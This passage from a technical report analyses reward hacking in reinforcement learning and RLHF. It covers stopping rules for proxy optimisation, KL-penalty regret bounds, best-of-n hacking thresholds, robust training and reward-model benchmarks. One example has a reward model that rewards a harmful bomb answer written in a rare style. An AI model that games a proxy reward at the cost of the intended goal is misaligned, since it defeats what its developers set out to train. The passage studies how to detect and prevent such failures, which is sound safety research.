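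Such a distance cannot have both of STARC's guarantees, as the same example shows. The optimal policy changes when the reward for staying in B passes 1.111. One proxy can set the reward just above this value and another just below it. The upper proxy has the same optimal policy as the true reward, so by completeness its distance from the true reward would be zero. The lower proxy causes a regret of 8, so by soundness its distance from the true reward would be at least some minimum. By the triangle inequality, the two proxies would then be at least that far apart. But as both proxies approach the threshold, the regret from confusing one with the other shrinks to zero, so by completeness the distance between them would have to shrink to zero too, which is a contradiction.

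A looser distance must therefore violate one of the bounds or the triangle inequality, or depend on more than the optimal policies. Skalse and Abate had already described which changes to a reward preserve the optimal policies in a given environment. Such a change can give each state any new value, as long as the rewards are adjusted so that the previously optimal actions achieve exactly that value and all other actions achieve less. Turning this condition into a useful distance was also an open problem in 2025.

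## How far a proxy reward can safely be optimised

A small STARC distance limits the worst loss over all pairs of policies, but it does not determine when a developer should stop training. Control engineers check whether a controller for one plant will also stabilise another by comparing the distance between the plants with the controller's stability margin. A similar margin for rewards has to depend on how hard training optimises the proxy, because a wrong reward causes harm through training.

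### The path of training through a polytope

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule from occupancy measures. As before, the occupancy measures form a flat-faced solid, or polytope, in which each reward is a direction. They measure how far a proxy is from the true reward by the angle θ between the two directions, which is a STARC distance.

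Suppose training always moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy return most per unit of distance. Inside the polytope, this is the direction of the proxy reward, so the true return also rises as long as the angle θ between the two rewards is below 90°. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along that face. If the new direction is more than 90° from the true reward, the true return starts to fall. Each further face turns the path farther from the proxy's direction, so this risk grows as training continues.

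The harmful proxy in the two-state environment behaves this way. It assigns 1.1 to staying in B, whereas the true reward assigns 2, and the angle between the two rewards is 21.4°. The polytope is a triangle, and training starts from an agent that acts at random.

| Point on the path | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Path reaches an edge | 9.95 | 14.2 |
| Best policy under the proxy | 10 | 10 |

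At the edge, the agent has stopped moving from B back to A. It can then raise the proxy return only by staying in A more often, which gains 0.05 under the proxy and loses 4.2 under the true reward.

### When to stop

Let d be the change in the occupancy measure from one policy to the next, and φ the angle between d and the proxy's direction. The true reward is at most θ away from the proxy, but the developer does not know on which side. In the worst case, it makes an angle of φ + θ with d. The true return can therefore fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as

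cos φ < sin θ.

The developer can calculate cos φ without the true reward, by dividing the gain in proxy return by the length of d and by the length of the proxy's component parallel to the polytope. The rule is to stop before the first step for which cos φ is below sin θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if cos φ never increases along the path, no other point on the path has a higher guaranteed true return than this stopping point. The guarantee covers all true rewards of a given size within an angle θ of the proxy. The path of steepest ascent meets the condition on cos φ.

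In the example, sin θ is 0.36, and cos φ is 1 until the path reaches the edge and 0.007 afterwards. The rule stops training at the edge, where the true return is 14.2.

Here cos φ acts as a stability margin. If it is below sin θ, the step lowers the return of some reward within an angle θ of the proxy. This condition is exact, as in the Georgiou-Smith theorem, and it adds two angles, as the arcsin inequality for the ν-gap does. But this margin applies to a single training step, whereas a controller keeps its margin for as long as it runs. Exceeding it also does less harm, since the true return may fall only slightly, while an unstable loop fails altogether.

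The rule can also stop training too soon. If the proxy reward for staying in B is 1.12, θ shrinks only to 20.6°, and the path reaches the edge at almost the same point but then turns the other way. Further training would raise the true return from 14.2 to 18. The rule still stops at the edge, because the same turn would lower the return under some other reward within 20.6° of the proxy.

### What stopping early costs

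Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy makes the true return fall. They generated grids, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip off, trees, and environments with random transitions. For each environment they drew two random rewards, took one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by moving in steps from it towards the other. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell. Falls were larger for proxies at larger angles to the true reward and for agents that gave more weight to the future, but the number of states made no detectable difference. Because the rewards were random, the 19.3% is weak evidence of how often a proxy written by a designer goes wrong.

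With the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented the fall in every case. The average loss of true reward was about 10% in the random environments, 20% in the trees, 30% to 41% in the plain grids and 44% with the cliff. A line fitted to the cases where full training would have caused a fall suggests that stopping was better on average only if the fall exceeded about a fifth of the range of returns, though individual results varied widely.

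A blog post about the work, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, drew two objections to the angle itself. In one, John Wentworth argued that Goodhart's law is about generalisation and not approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the true utility everywhere, optimising it loses at most 2ε of true utility. Problems arise when a proxy fails completely in some regime, as when the British paid for dead snakes and people began to farm snakes. One of the paper's authors replied that the angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, so two rewards that agree only on familiar behaviour need not be close. This answers the objection to the theorem, but the developer still needs a bound on θ and cannot get one from familiar behaviour.

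The other objection was that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. In a Mario game with a proxy that rewards moving right, early training makes the character more likely to fall into a pit. A rule that guarded against a later drop in every reward that rises at first, including a bonus for falling into pits, would stop training before the character got past the first obstacle. Another commenter partly agreed but pointed out that a bound on θ can exclude such perverse rewards.

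If the assumed θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest alternating between training and data collection. The developer trains until the rule's stopping condition is met, uses a resource-intensive evaluation of the true reward to improve the proxy, and continues with a smaller θ. They prove that this procedure reaches the true optimum if the evaluations make θ shrink to zero, a guarantee that iterated identification and control design lacks.

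### Regret under a fixed penalty

Language-model developers usually limit optimisation with a KL penalty rather than a stopping rule. For a single choice of answer, the regret can then be calculated exactly. The result below was derived for this report and is not a published theorem. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) had already bounded the same kind of loss using the KL divergence from the optimal policy.

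Let r be the true reward of each answer to a prompt and r̂ the proxy reward. The value of a policy π is its true reward minus the penalty,

V(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The best policy π_r is again proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β). Taking logarithms gives

r(y) = β log( π_r(y)/π_ref(y) ) + c,

where c is the same for all answers. Substituting this into V turns it into

V(π) = c − β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

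The best policy has a divergence of zero from itself, so its value is c. Training on the proxy produces π_r̂ instead, and its regret is

regret = β · KL(π_r̂ ‖ π_r).

To bound this, let e = r̂ − r be the error of the proxy, D its range (the largest error minus the smallest) and ē its average under π_r̂. Since π_r is proportional to π_r̂ · e^(−e/β), with the first e in the exponential being the usual constant,

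KL(π_r̂ ‖ π_r) = log E[ exp((ē − e)/β) ],

where the expectation is over answers from π_r̂. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, says that the right-hand side is at most D²/(8β²). Therefore

regret ≤ D²/(8β).

Suppose two answers are equally likely before training, with true rewards of 1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 0.5 and 0.6. The errors are −0.5 and 0.6, so D is 1.1.

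| β | True reward after training on the proxy | Regret | D²/(8β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 15 |

The STARC distance is at its maximum in every row because the proxy always ranks the two answers the wrong way round. A distance that does not depend on how hard training optimises the proxy cannot distinguish the first row, where the mistake hardly matters, from the last, where it causes a total loss. The bound is nearly exact for large β but far too high for small β, where Wentworth's argument gives a better limit because regret can never exceed D.

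The bound also works as a margin. To keep the regret below ε, the range of the error must stay below √(8βε), which is 0.2 for β = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. A developer who is unsure of a reward model can raise β, which corresponds to lowering the controller's gain for P₂.

STARC can also err in the other direction. A proxy equal to ten times the true reward has a STARC distance of zero, but with β = 1 its regret in this example is 0.31, twice that of the proxy with the wrong ranking. The policy trained on the inflated proxy nearly always gives the better answer, and its regret comes entirely from moving farther from the starting policy than the penalty justifies. This regret is a real loss if the starting policy has good qualities that the reward does not measure, but not if the penalty is only a precaution against errors in the proxy.

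No lower bound of the same form exists, because the proxy may have a large error on an answer that hardly ever appears. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain answer once in a billion times, and the proxy scores it one unit above all the others although it is no better. The trained policy gives this answer 0.002% of the time with β = 0.1, and 99% of the time with β = 0.04.

### The hacking threshold

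*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler setting, best-of-n sampling, to study when further optimisation starts to lower the true reward. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. The model does not change, and a larger n means harder optimisation. The hacking threshold is the value of n beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising.

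A simple case shows how low it can be. Replace each answer's proxy score by its percentile u, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the true reward equals u up to the 95th percentile but is zero above it. Such a proxy ranks about 90% of random pairs correctly. The best of n answers has a percentile with density n·u^(n−1), so the expected true reward is

n/(n + 1) · 0.95^(n+1).

This is 0.45 for a single answer, peaks at 0.62 for n = 4, and falls to 0.32 for n = 20 and below 0.01 for n = 100.

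Not every wrong proxy produces such a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is too high by the same amount everywhere never causes a decline. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under best-of-n and similar methods, any bounded true reward changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

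That conclusion is too general. Suppose that answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and those in the top 0.1% have a true reward of 1, and all others 0. Under best-of-n, the expected true reward is then 0.40 for n = 1, 0.61 for n = 3, 0.05 for n = 50 and 0.99 for n = 5,000, so it changes direction twice as n grows. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

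This matters for HedgeTune, the method Khalaf and colleagues propose, because it looks for a setting where the slope of the true reward is zero. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, for instance from a reward model that takes too much compute to use routinely. They tested it on 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt, with a proxy that was wrong only about the top few percent. When the proxy was wrong about the top 5%, a softened version of best-of-n, which sometimes picks an answer other than the highest-scoring one, gained about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. They also trained small reward models on the choices of a larger one. Some of these had a threshold that HedgeTune could find, while others were so poor that the best setting was to use the original model unchanged.

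In reinforcement learning, true performance can start to fall early in training, even as the proxy reward rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO, a method that scores each answer relative to others sampled for the same prompt. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 0.50 to 0.33. After the full run, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 0.43 lower than before training, and the answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

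The logged KL divergence at step 45 was 0.007. If the log measured KL over whole answers, divergences this small would allow the accuracy of sampled answers to change by at most about 0.08 between the two steps, so the log probably gives an average per token. A KL value found safe in one project may therefore represent a quite different amount of divergence in another. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier work often treats the proxy as given, without examining how much divergence its preference data can support.

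### Training against the worst plausible reward

Just as engineers design one controller for a whole set of plants, a developer can train one policy for every reward that the proxy leaves plausible. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider all true rewards that have a correlation of r with the proxy on the behaviour of a reference policy, and maximise the worst of them. They scale every reward so that its average under the reference policy is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the new policy earns an average proxy reward of g, its worst true reward is

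r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

The number χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the reference policy's. If the new policy does something the reference policy never does, the correlation puts no limit on how low the true reward can be there.

Setting r = cos θ and g = √χ² · cos φ simplifies the formula to √χ² · cos(θ + φ). The new policy is therefore guaranteed to improve on the reference policy exactly when θ + φ is below 90°. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule is based on the same condition, but the angles here give more weight to what the reference policy does often. The developer can estimate r from a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, which is easier than bounding an angle over all states and actions.

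Liu, Sun and Zheng compared their max-min training with ORPO, an earlier method that optimises the proxy with a penalty on √χ². The five tasks were controlling traffic, choosing pandemic restrictions, managing blood glucose, watering tomatoes and training a language model. The traffic proxy rewards speed, while the true reward counts commuting time. The pandemic proxy leaves out political cost. In the table, 0 is the reward of the reference policy. The worst case leaves out behaviour that the reference policy never showed.

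| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −28 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min training improved the worst case in every task, but it earned less true reward than ORPO in three of the five. Its worst-case scores were also all negative, while keeping the reference policy would score zero. Judged by the max-min objective, training therefore produced policies worse than the one it started from.

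Narrowing the set of possible true rewards improves the worst case. When Liu, Sun and Zheng assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of the proxy's features, the worst case rose to 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic, with true rewards of 16.5 and 3.7. These guarantees depend on having the right features. Using the true reward's features, some of which the proxy lacked, the worst case was −0.12 for traffic and −0.17 for the pandemic.

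The results also depend heavily on the choice of r. With r = 0.1, the true reward fell below the reference policy's in all four tasks reported at that setting. Excessive caution should only keep a policy close to the reference, so the drop is probably due partly to the training, which uses a neural network to estimate how the two policies' behaviour differs. Values near 0.9 worked well for glucose and the pandemic but badly for traffic and tomatoes. Liu, Sun and Zheng acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose r when the true reward is unknown, and suggest measuring the correlation on a labelled sample or minimising the worst regret over different values of r.

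Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use regret for a different set of rewards. They start with all distributions of rewards within a Wasserstein distance δ of the proxy. Only the average reward of each answer affects the result, so for each prompt the set reduces to all rewards whose absolute errors, summed over the answers, are at most δ. Ordinary robust training would maximise the lowest true reward the policy could get over this set. Wang and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the same reward. A reward under which every policy does badly gives little reason to prefer one policy to another.

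In the two-answer example, the errors total 1.1, so let δ = 1.1. Optimising the proxy without any penalty always gives the worse answer. Maximising the lowest reward gives each answer half the time, while minimising the largest regret gives the better one 45% of the time. The regret method does slightly worse here because it still gives some weight to the proxy's ranking, which is wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that it never does worse than the other method if the proxy ranks all answers correctly.

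They tested a practical version on a language model with half a billion parameters, using one reward model as the proxy and a stronger one as the measure of true reward. The two agreed on 85.7% of pairs. The best-performing version raises δ as the policy moves away from its starting point. The table gives each method's highest true reward during training, as an improvement over the starting policy, averaged over five runs. PPO is an older standard training method.

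| Method | Highest true reward | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the largest regret | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Maximise the lowest reward | 0.79 | 33 |

Protecting against the lowest reward therefore did more harm than good in this test, while protecting against regret helped. But Wang and colleagues note that every method can deteriorate once the policy has moved too far. A developer who wants the 1.43 still has to know when to stop optimising, which in the experiment was determined using the stronger reward model.

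## Language-model reward models: test accuracy and results after training

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons where it gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. Accuracy is an open-loop measure because the test answers predate the policy's training, which changes the answers the policy gives.

### Low error and high regret

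Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study what a low test error guarantees in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure error as the average absolute difference between the learned and true reward over a data distribution D, divided by the range of the true reward. They assume that training finds a policy optimal for the learned reward, and measure its regret as a fraction of the range of returns. For a given error ε and regret limit L, they call D safe if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a regret below L. An error-regret mismatch is a low error combined with a high regret.

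If D gives every state and action some probability, it is safe for a small enough ε. A summary of the paper by Lukas Fluri gives a sufficient condition:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of J / range of R) · (smallest probability in D) · L.

This condition is nearly exact, since no general condition of this form can allow an error more than √2 times as large. The smallest probability in D makes the condition hard to meet, because a language model can give an enormous number of answers and most hardly ever appear in the data.

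Suppose that someone asks a chatbot how to build a bomb, and that there are only three possible answers:

| Answer | Share of data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful answer in ordinary English | 39.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer in a rare style | 0.1% | 0 | 1.1 |

Fluri's example of a rare style is text with a cat emoji in place of every space. The reward model is wrong only about this style, so its average error is 0.0011 and its accuracy on random pairs of answers with different true rewards is 99.75%. But a policy that optimises the learned reward perfectly always gives the harmful answer in the rare style, so it has the maximum regret of 1.

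For a single answer to a single prompt, the condition simplifies to ε < 0.001 · L/√2, so it guarantees a regret below 1 only if the error is under 0.0007. The actual limit here is 0.001, because the smallest error that makes a harmful answer win comes from raising the score of the rarest harmful answer by 1.

More generally, D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and everything it does makes up less than ε of the data. Collecting different data doesn't help if at least 1/ε policies have that much regret and no two of them ever do the same thing, because every distribution is then unsafe. With ε = 0.001, a thousand harmful styles are enough, since in any dataset at least one of them makes up no more than 0.1% of the data.

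Fluri and colleagues prove similar results for training with a penalty. If the starting policy is not optimal, a small enough error guarantees that training improves it. But for any fixed error, regret can still be high under a KL penalty if the starting policy gives some bad answer rarely enough.

The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty shows why. Suppose the starting policy gives the three answers as often as they occur in the data, and β = 0.1. The score of 1.1 then raises the rare answer's share only from 0.1% to 0.45%, so the penalty prevents the failure. A higher score brings it back:

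| Starting probability of the rare answer | Score at which the trained policy gives it 99% of the time | Average error of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 2.1 | 0.002 |
| 1 in a million | 2.8 | 0.000003 |
| 1 in a billion | 3.5 | 0.000000003 |

As an answer becomes rarer, the required score grows only with the logarithm of that rarity, while the average error falls almost in proportion to that rarity. For very rare answers, therefore, no achievable test error is small enough to rule out the failure.

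These worst-case theorems prove that a bad reward model with low error exists, but not that a developer is likely to train one. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and offers the results only as a possible explanation of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get harmful answers from a model trained to refuse.

For training without a penalty, the paper also gives exact conditions for safety as linear inequalities on D. In the example, they require each of the three answers to make up more than ε of the data. In general, the inequalities depend on the true reward and on which policies are bad. A developer who knew these would not need a reward model, and identification for control has the same circularity.

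### RewardBench 2 and shared lineage

In practice, developers compare reward models on public benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts to test reward models on factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In every area but the last, the reward model scores four answers to each prompt and succeeds if it gives the only correct one the highest score, so random scores would succeed 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. The best reward model scored 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on following precise instructions.

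Malik and colleagues then tested whether the RewardBench 2 score predicts how useful a reward model is. For best-of-n selection, they had the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The average quality of the selected answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

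The relationship was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO and a KL penalty of β = 0.05. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Reward models with low scores tended to give poor results, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good ones. These results were close to the 60.3 of a version that Tulu's developers had trained directly on preference data. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint over several training settings, which hides any decline later in training.

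Some high-scoring reward models gave much worse results. They had a different lineage from the policy, meaning that developers had built them from a different language model. For example, a reward model built from Llama 3.1 Instruct was a poor choice for training Tulu, although both descend from the same base model. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO, though lineage had the stronger effect. The drop persisted with a weaker penalty of β = 0.0325. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of using the published reward model.

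Best-of-n is easier to predict partly because it optimises less. Choosing among 16 answers makes any particular answer at most 16 times as likely, so the rare harmful style in the bomb example could rise from 0.1% to at most 1.6%. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. The two tests also cover different ranges of reward models, since the 17 used with PPO all had to share Tulu's tokenizer.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

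Best-of-n also uses only the ranking of the answers, while reinforcement learning depends on how far apart their scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this dependence in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's own answers to a prompt.

Policy-gradient training, which includes PPO and GRPO, repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the average score fastest. In the simplest case, each answer y has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. Without a penalty, the logit grows at the rate

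π(y) · (r(y) − r̄),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability and r̄ is the policy's current average score. If all the likely answers score about the same, every logit hardly moves.

Suppose a policy gives answers A and B about half the time each and almost never gives C. The true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. A reward model that scores the answers 1, 0.98 and −1 ranks every pair correctly, but A's logit grows at a rate of 0.005, compared with 0.25 under the true reward, so the same progress takes fifty times as long. A higher learning rate would not solve this if there is a KL penalty. With β = 0.1, the best policy under this reward model gives A only 55% of the time, while the best policy under the true reward gives A almost always.

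Razin and colleagues prove that as the variance falls, the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly but gives a high score to one good answer. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because one that singles out a good answer helps a policy that already gives this answer sometimes but does little for a policy that almost never gives it.

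To test the theory, they trained reward models for Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. A stronger reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. They varied the share of training data that came from the policy's own answers, and the rest came from a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the true scores without changing their order. All rewards used the same overall scale.

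| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half and half | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed true reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and Razin and colleagues designed one of them to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. The negative correlation with accuracy therefore does not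 mean that accuracy is harmful in general.

Accuracy matters more as training continues. In the first few passes, training on an imperfect reward model could work better than training on the true reward, but the gains levelled off sooner and could reverse. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also generally reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. High variance can be harmful when accuracy is low. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in the true reward.

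These results support testing a reward model on the policy's own answers, much as engineers fit a model to closed-loop data. The reward model with the highest accuracy on the dataset's answers (76.2%) had the lowest accuracy on the policy's answers of any reward model trained in the ordinary way.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Accuracy also counts every wrongly ranked pair as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by some of the same researchers (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, April 2026), sorts reward errors by their effect on policy-gradient training.

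A reward model's error is harmful if a bad answer gets the highest score, which can lead to reward hacking. An error can also be harmful if a common bad answer gets a middling score, because the policy may keep producing that answer for a long time before it produces a better one.

An error in an answer's score is usually harmless if the score is below the policy's current average, because by the formula for logits the answer then tends to become less likely whatever its exact score. The exception is an error that gives the best answer a low score. Errors on answers that the policy hardly ever gives are also harmless over a limited training time.

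An error is helpful if it gives a low score to a common, mediocre answer that would otherwise distract training from the best one. Shang and colleagues illustrate this with true rewards of 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest. Suppose the policy gives the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20%, with the other 79% spread over many bad answers. The average reward is −0.62. Training on the true reward then gives these rates:

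- Best answer: 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016
- Mediocre answer: 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284

The mediocre answer's logit grows about 17 times as fast as the best answer's, and the best answer at first becomes less likely. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, that answer's logit falls slightly and only the best answer's logit grows. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best answer starts out rare enough. The proof treats the answers as unrelated, but in a real language model, learning one answer also changes the probability of similar ones, so a mediocre answer that resembles the best one may not delay training.

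The claim about rare answers and the findings of Fluri and colleagues, whose failures come from errors on such answers, can both be true of the same reward model because they concern different amounts of training. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on rare answers change the trained policy by at most a chosen amount if those answers start with a low enough probability. The allowed starting probability shrinks exponentially as training continues. For errors of size 1 and a change of at most one percentage point, it is about 1 in a million after one unit of training time and 1 in 24 billion after two. Fluri and colleagues consider the policy that is optimal for the learned reward, which training approaches if it continues long enough. Which result is more relevant therefore depends on how hard the developer optimises the reward model.

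The classification led to a new measure, harm-aware accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts a test item as correct if the preferred answer scores higher than every rejected one. Harm-aware accuracy also counts it as correct if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average score for that prompt. For example, if the average is 0.5, the preferred answer scores 0.2, and the only rejected answer scores 0.3, the item is wrong under ordinary accuracy but correct under harm-aware accuracy. A second version gives more weight to answers that the policy is likely to give.

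Shang and colleagues trained four language models of one to three billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the gain in true reward than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually lost less true reward than choosing the one with the highest ordinary accuracy. Weighting by probability did not help consistently.

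However, all the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, chance alone produces a correlation at least as strong as 0.4, positive or negative, about one time in six. A reward model can also get a perfect result on this measure without ranking any test answers correctly, if a policy's own answers generally score higher than those in the test.

Shang and colleagues suggest that the correlations are weak because rankings contain only part of the information in the true reward, and because benchmarks often lack the prompts and answers that matter in training. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor than accuracy on examples from the training prompts.

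The theory had clearer practical success in a test of partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a language model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that followed both could lead it to learn both. Partial credit worked well when the two instructions were about equally easy at the start of training.

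### Reward distances for language models

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published calculation of EPIC, DARD or STARC for a large language-model reward model, though the mathematics is straightforward. When training treats a whole answer as one action, the conversation ends after it, and the canonical forms of all three distances reduce to subtracting the average score for each prompt. The remaining steps are to put the centred scores of the two rewards on the same scale and compare them.

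Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) made the closest attempt, using small models, in *Learning from Failures*. They trained language models of 135 to 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They tried to infer that reward from the trained models' answers, and measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards with a version of STARC. Their new method emphasizes pairs of answers that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The table gives results for four of their six versions. AUC measures how well the inferred reward separates toxic from non-toxic text, and a perfect score is 1. A lower distance is better.

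| Method | AUC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum margin | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Standard, maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| New, maximum entropy, errors found with true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| New, maximum entropy, errors found without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

According to the paper's text, the version that works without labels has the lowest distance, but the paper's table shows the opposite. The best classifier has one of the largest distances. A model trained on the new method's reward gave toxic answers about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for the standard method and 4% for the true reward. These figures do not compare versions of the new method, so they do not show whether AUC or the distance is the better predictor.

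The distance also differs from STARC because Patel and colleagues subtract one average from all the scores instead of one for each prompt. Suppose each of two prompts has two answers, with true rewards of 1 and 0. A reward model that gives 1 and 0 for the first prompt and 11 and 10 for the second leads to the same policy as the true rewards. Subtracting each prompt's own average gives a distance of 0, but subtracting a single average gives 1, halfway to the maximum of 2. Human comparisons don't determine each prompt's offset, so such differences can easily arise.

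The main obstacle is that there is no true reward to compare with. Yu and colleagues recommend distance measures when a dataset contains true rewards, but human preference data contain only choices. Researchers can substitute a stronger reward model, as Razin and colleagues did, but the distance then measures agreement with that model, including its mistakes.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares how reward models rank responses to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models that shared a base model or developer, or were similar in size, tended to give similar rankings, and the paper concludes that reward models appear to inherit biases from their base models. This may be relevant to the effect of lineage in RewardBench 2, though one prompt is a narrow test.

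Researchers have used EPIC to evaluate models that score images in control tasks with a known reward, which avoid the main obstacle. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that EPIC reduces to an ordinary correlation when both rewards depend only on the next state. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that its training method reduces the EPIC distance to the true reward in every environment tested, and that policies learn faster.

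*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) measured the EPIC distance between repeatedly redesigned rewards for simulated robots and the benchmark's own reward. Redesign did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's, and distance did not predict how well the trained policies performed. The rank correlations between distance and performance were −0.08 and 0.08 in two groups of tasks, though they reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks. The transitions used to compute the distances came from an already competent policy. Such transitions can hide serious errors, as they did with Gleave and colleagues' Mirage reward, so the result may reflect the choice of transitions as much as a weakness of EPIC.

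Even with a true reward and good coverage, a distance that ignores scale would not detect low variance. In the example with answers A, B and C, the EPIC distance between the true reward and the slow reward model is 0.25 if all three answers count equally. It is practically zero on the answers the policy gives, because A and B are in the right order and only the size of the difference is wrong. Shang and colleagues note more generally that errors can slow training even if they preserve the policy ordering, and can be harmless or helpful even if they change it.

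*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) instead predicts the trained policy directly. It starts with several policies already trained from the same language model on different rewards. If training used a KL penalty, each policy's reward can be recovered from log(π/π_ref), as in the earlier regret calculation. PoEM scores a small sample of answers with the new reward, subtracts each prompt's average, and finds the weighted sum of these logarithms that best fits the scores. It then combines the existing policies with the same weights to predict the policy that training on the new reward would produce.

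In theory, the prediction is exact if the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones and each old policy is optimal for its reward. In tests with such combined rewards, mostly on a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, PoEM recovered most of the reward that actual training gained. Its errors were often similar in size to the difference between two training runs. For other rewards, the fit on held-out answers indicates whether the existing policies are varied enough for a useful prediction.

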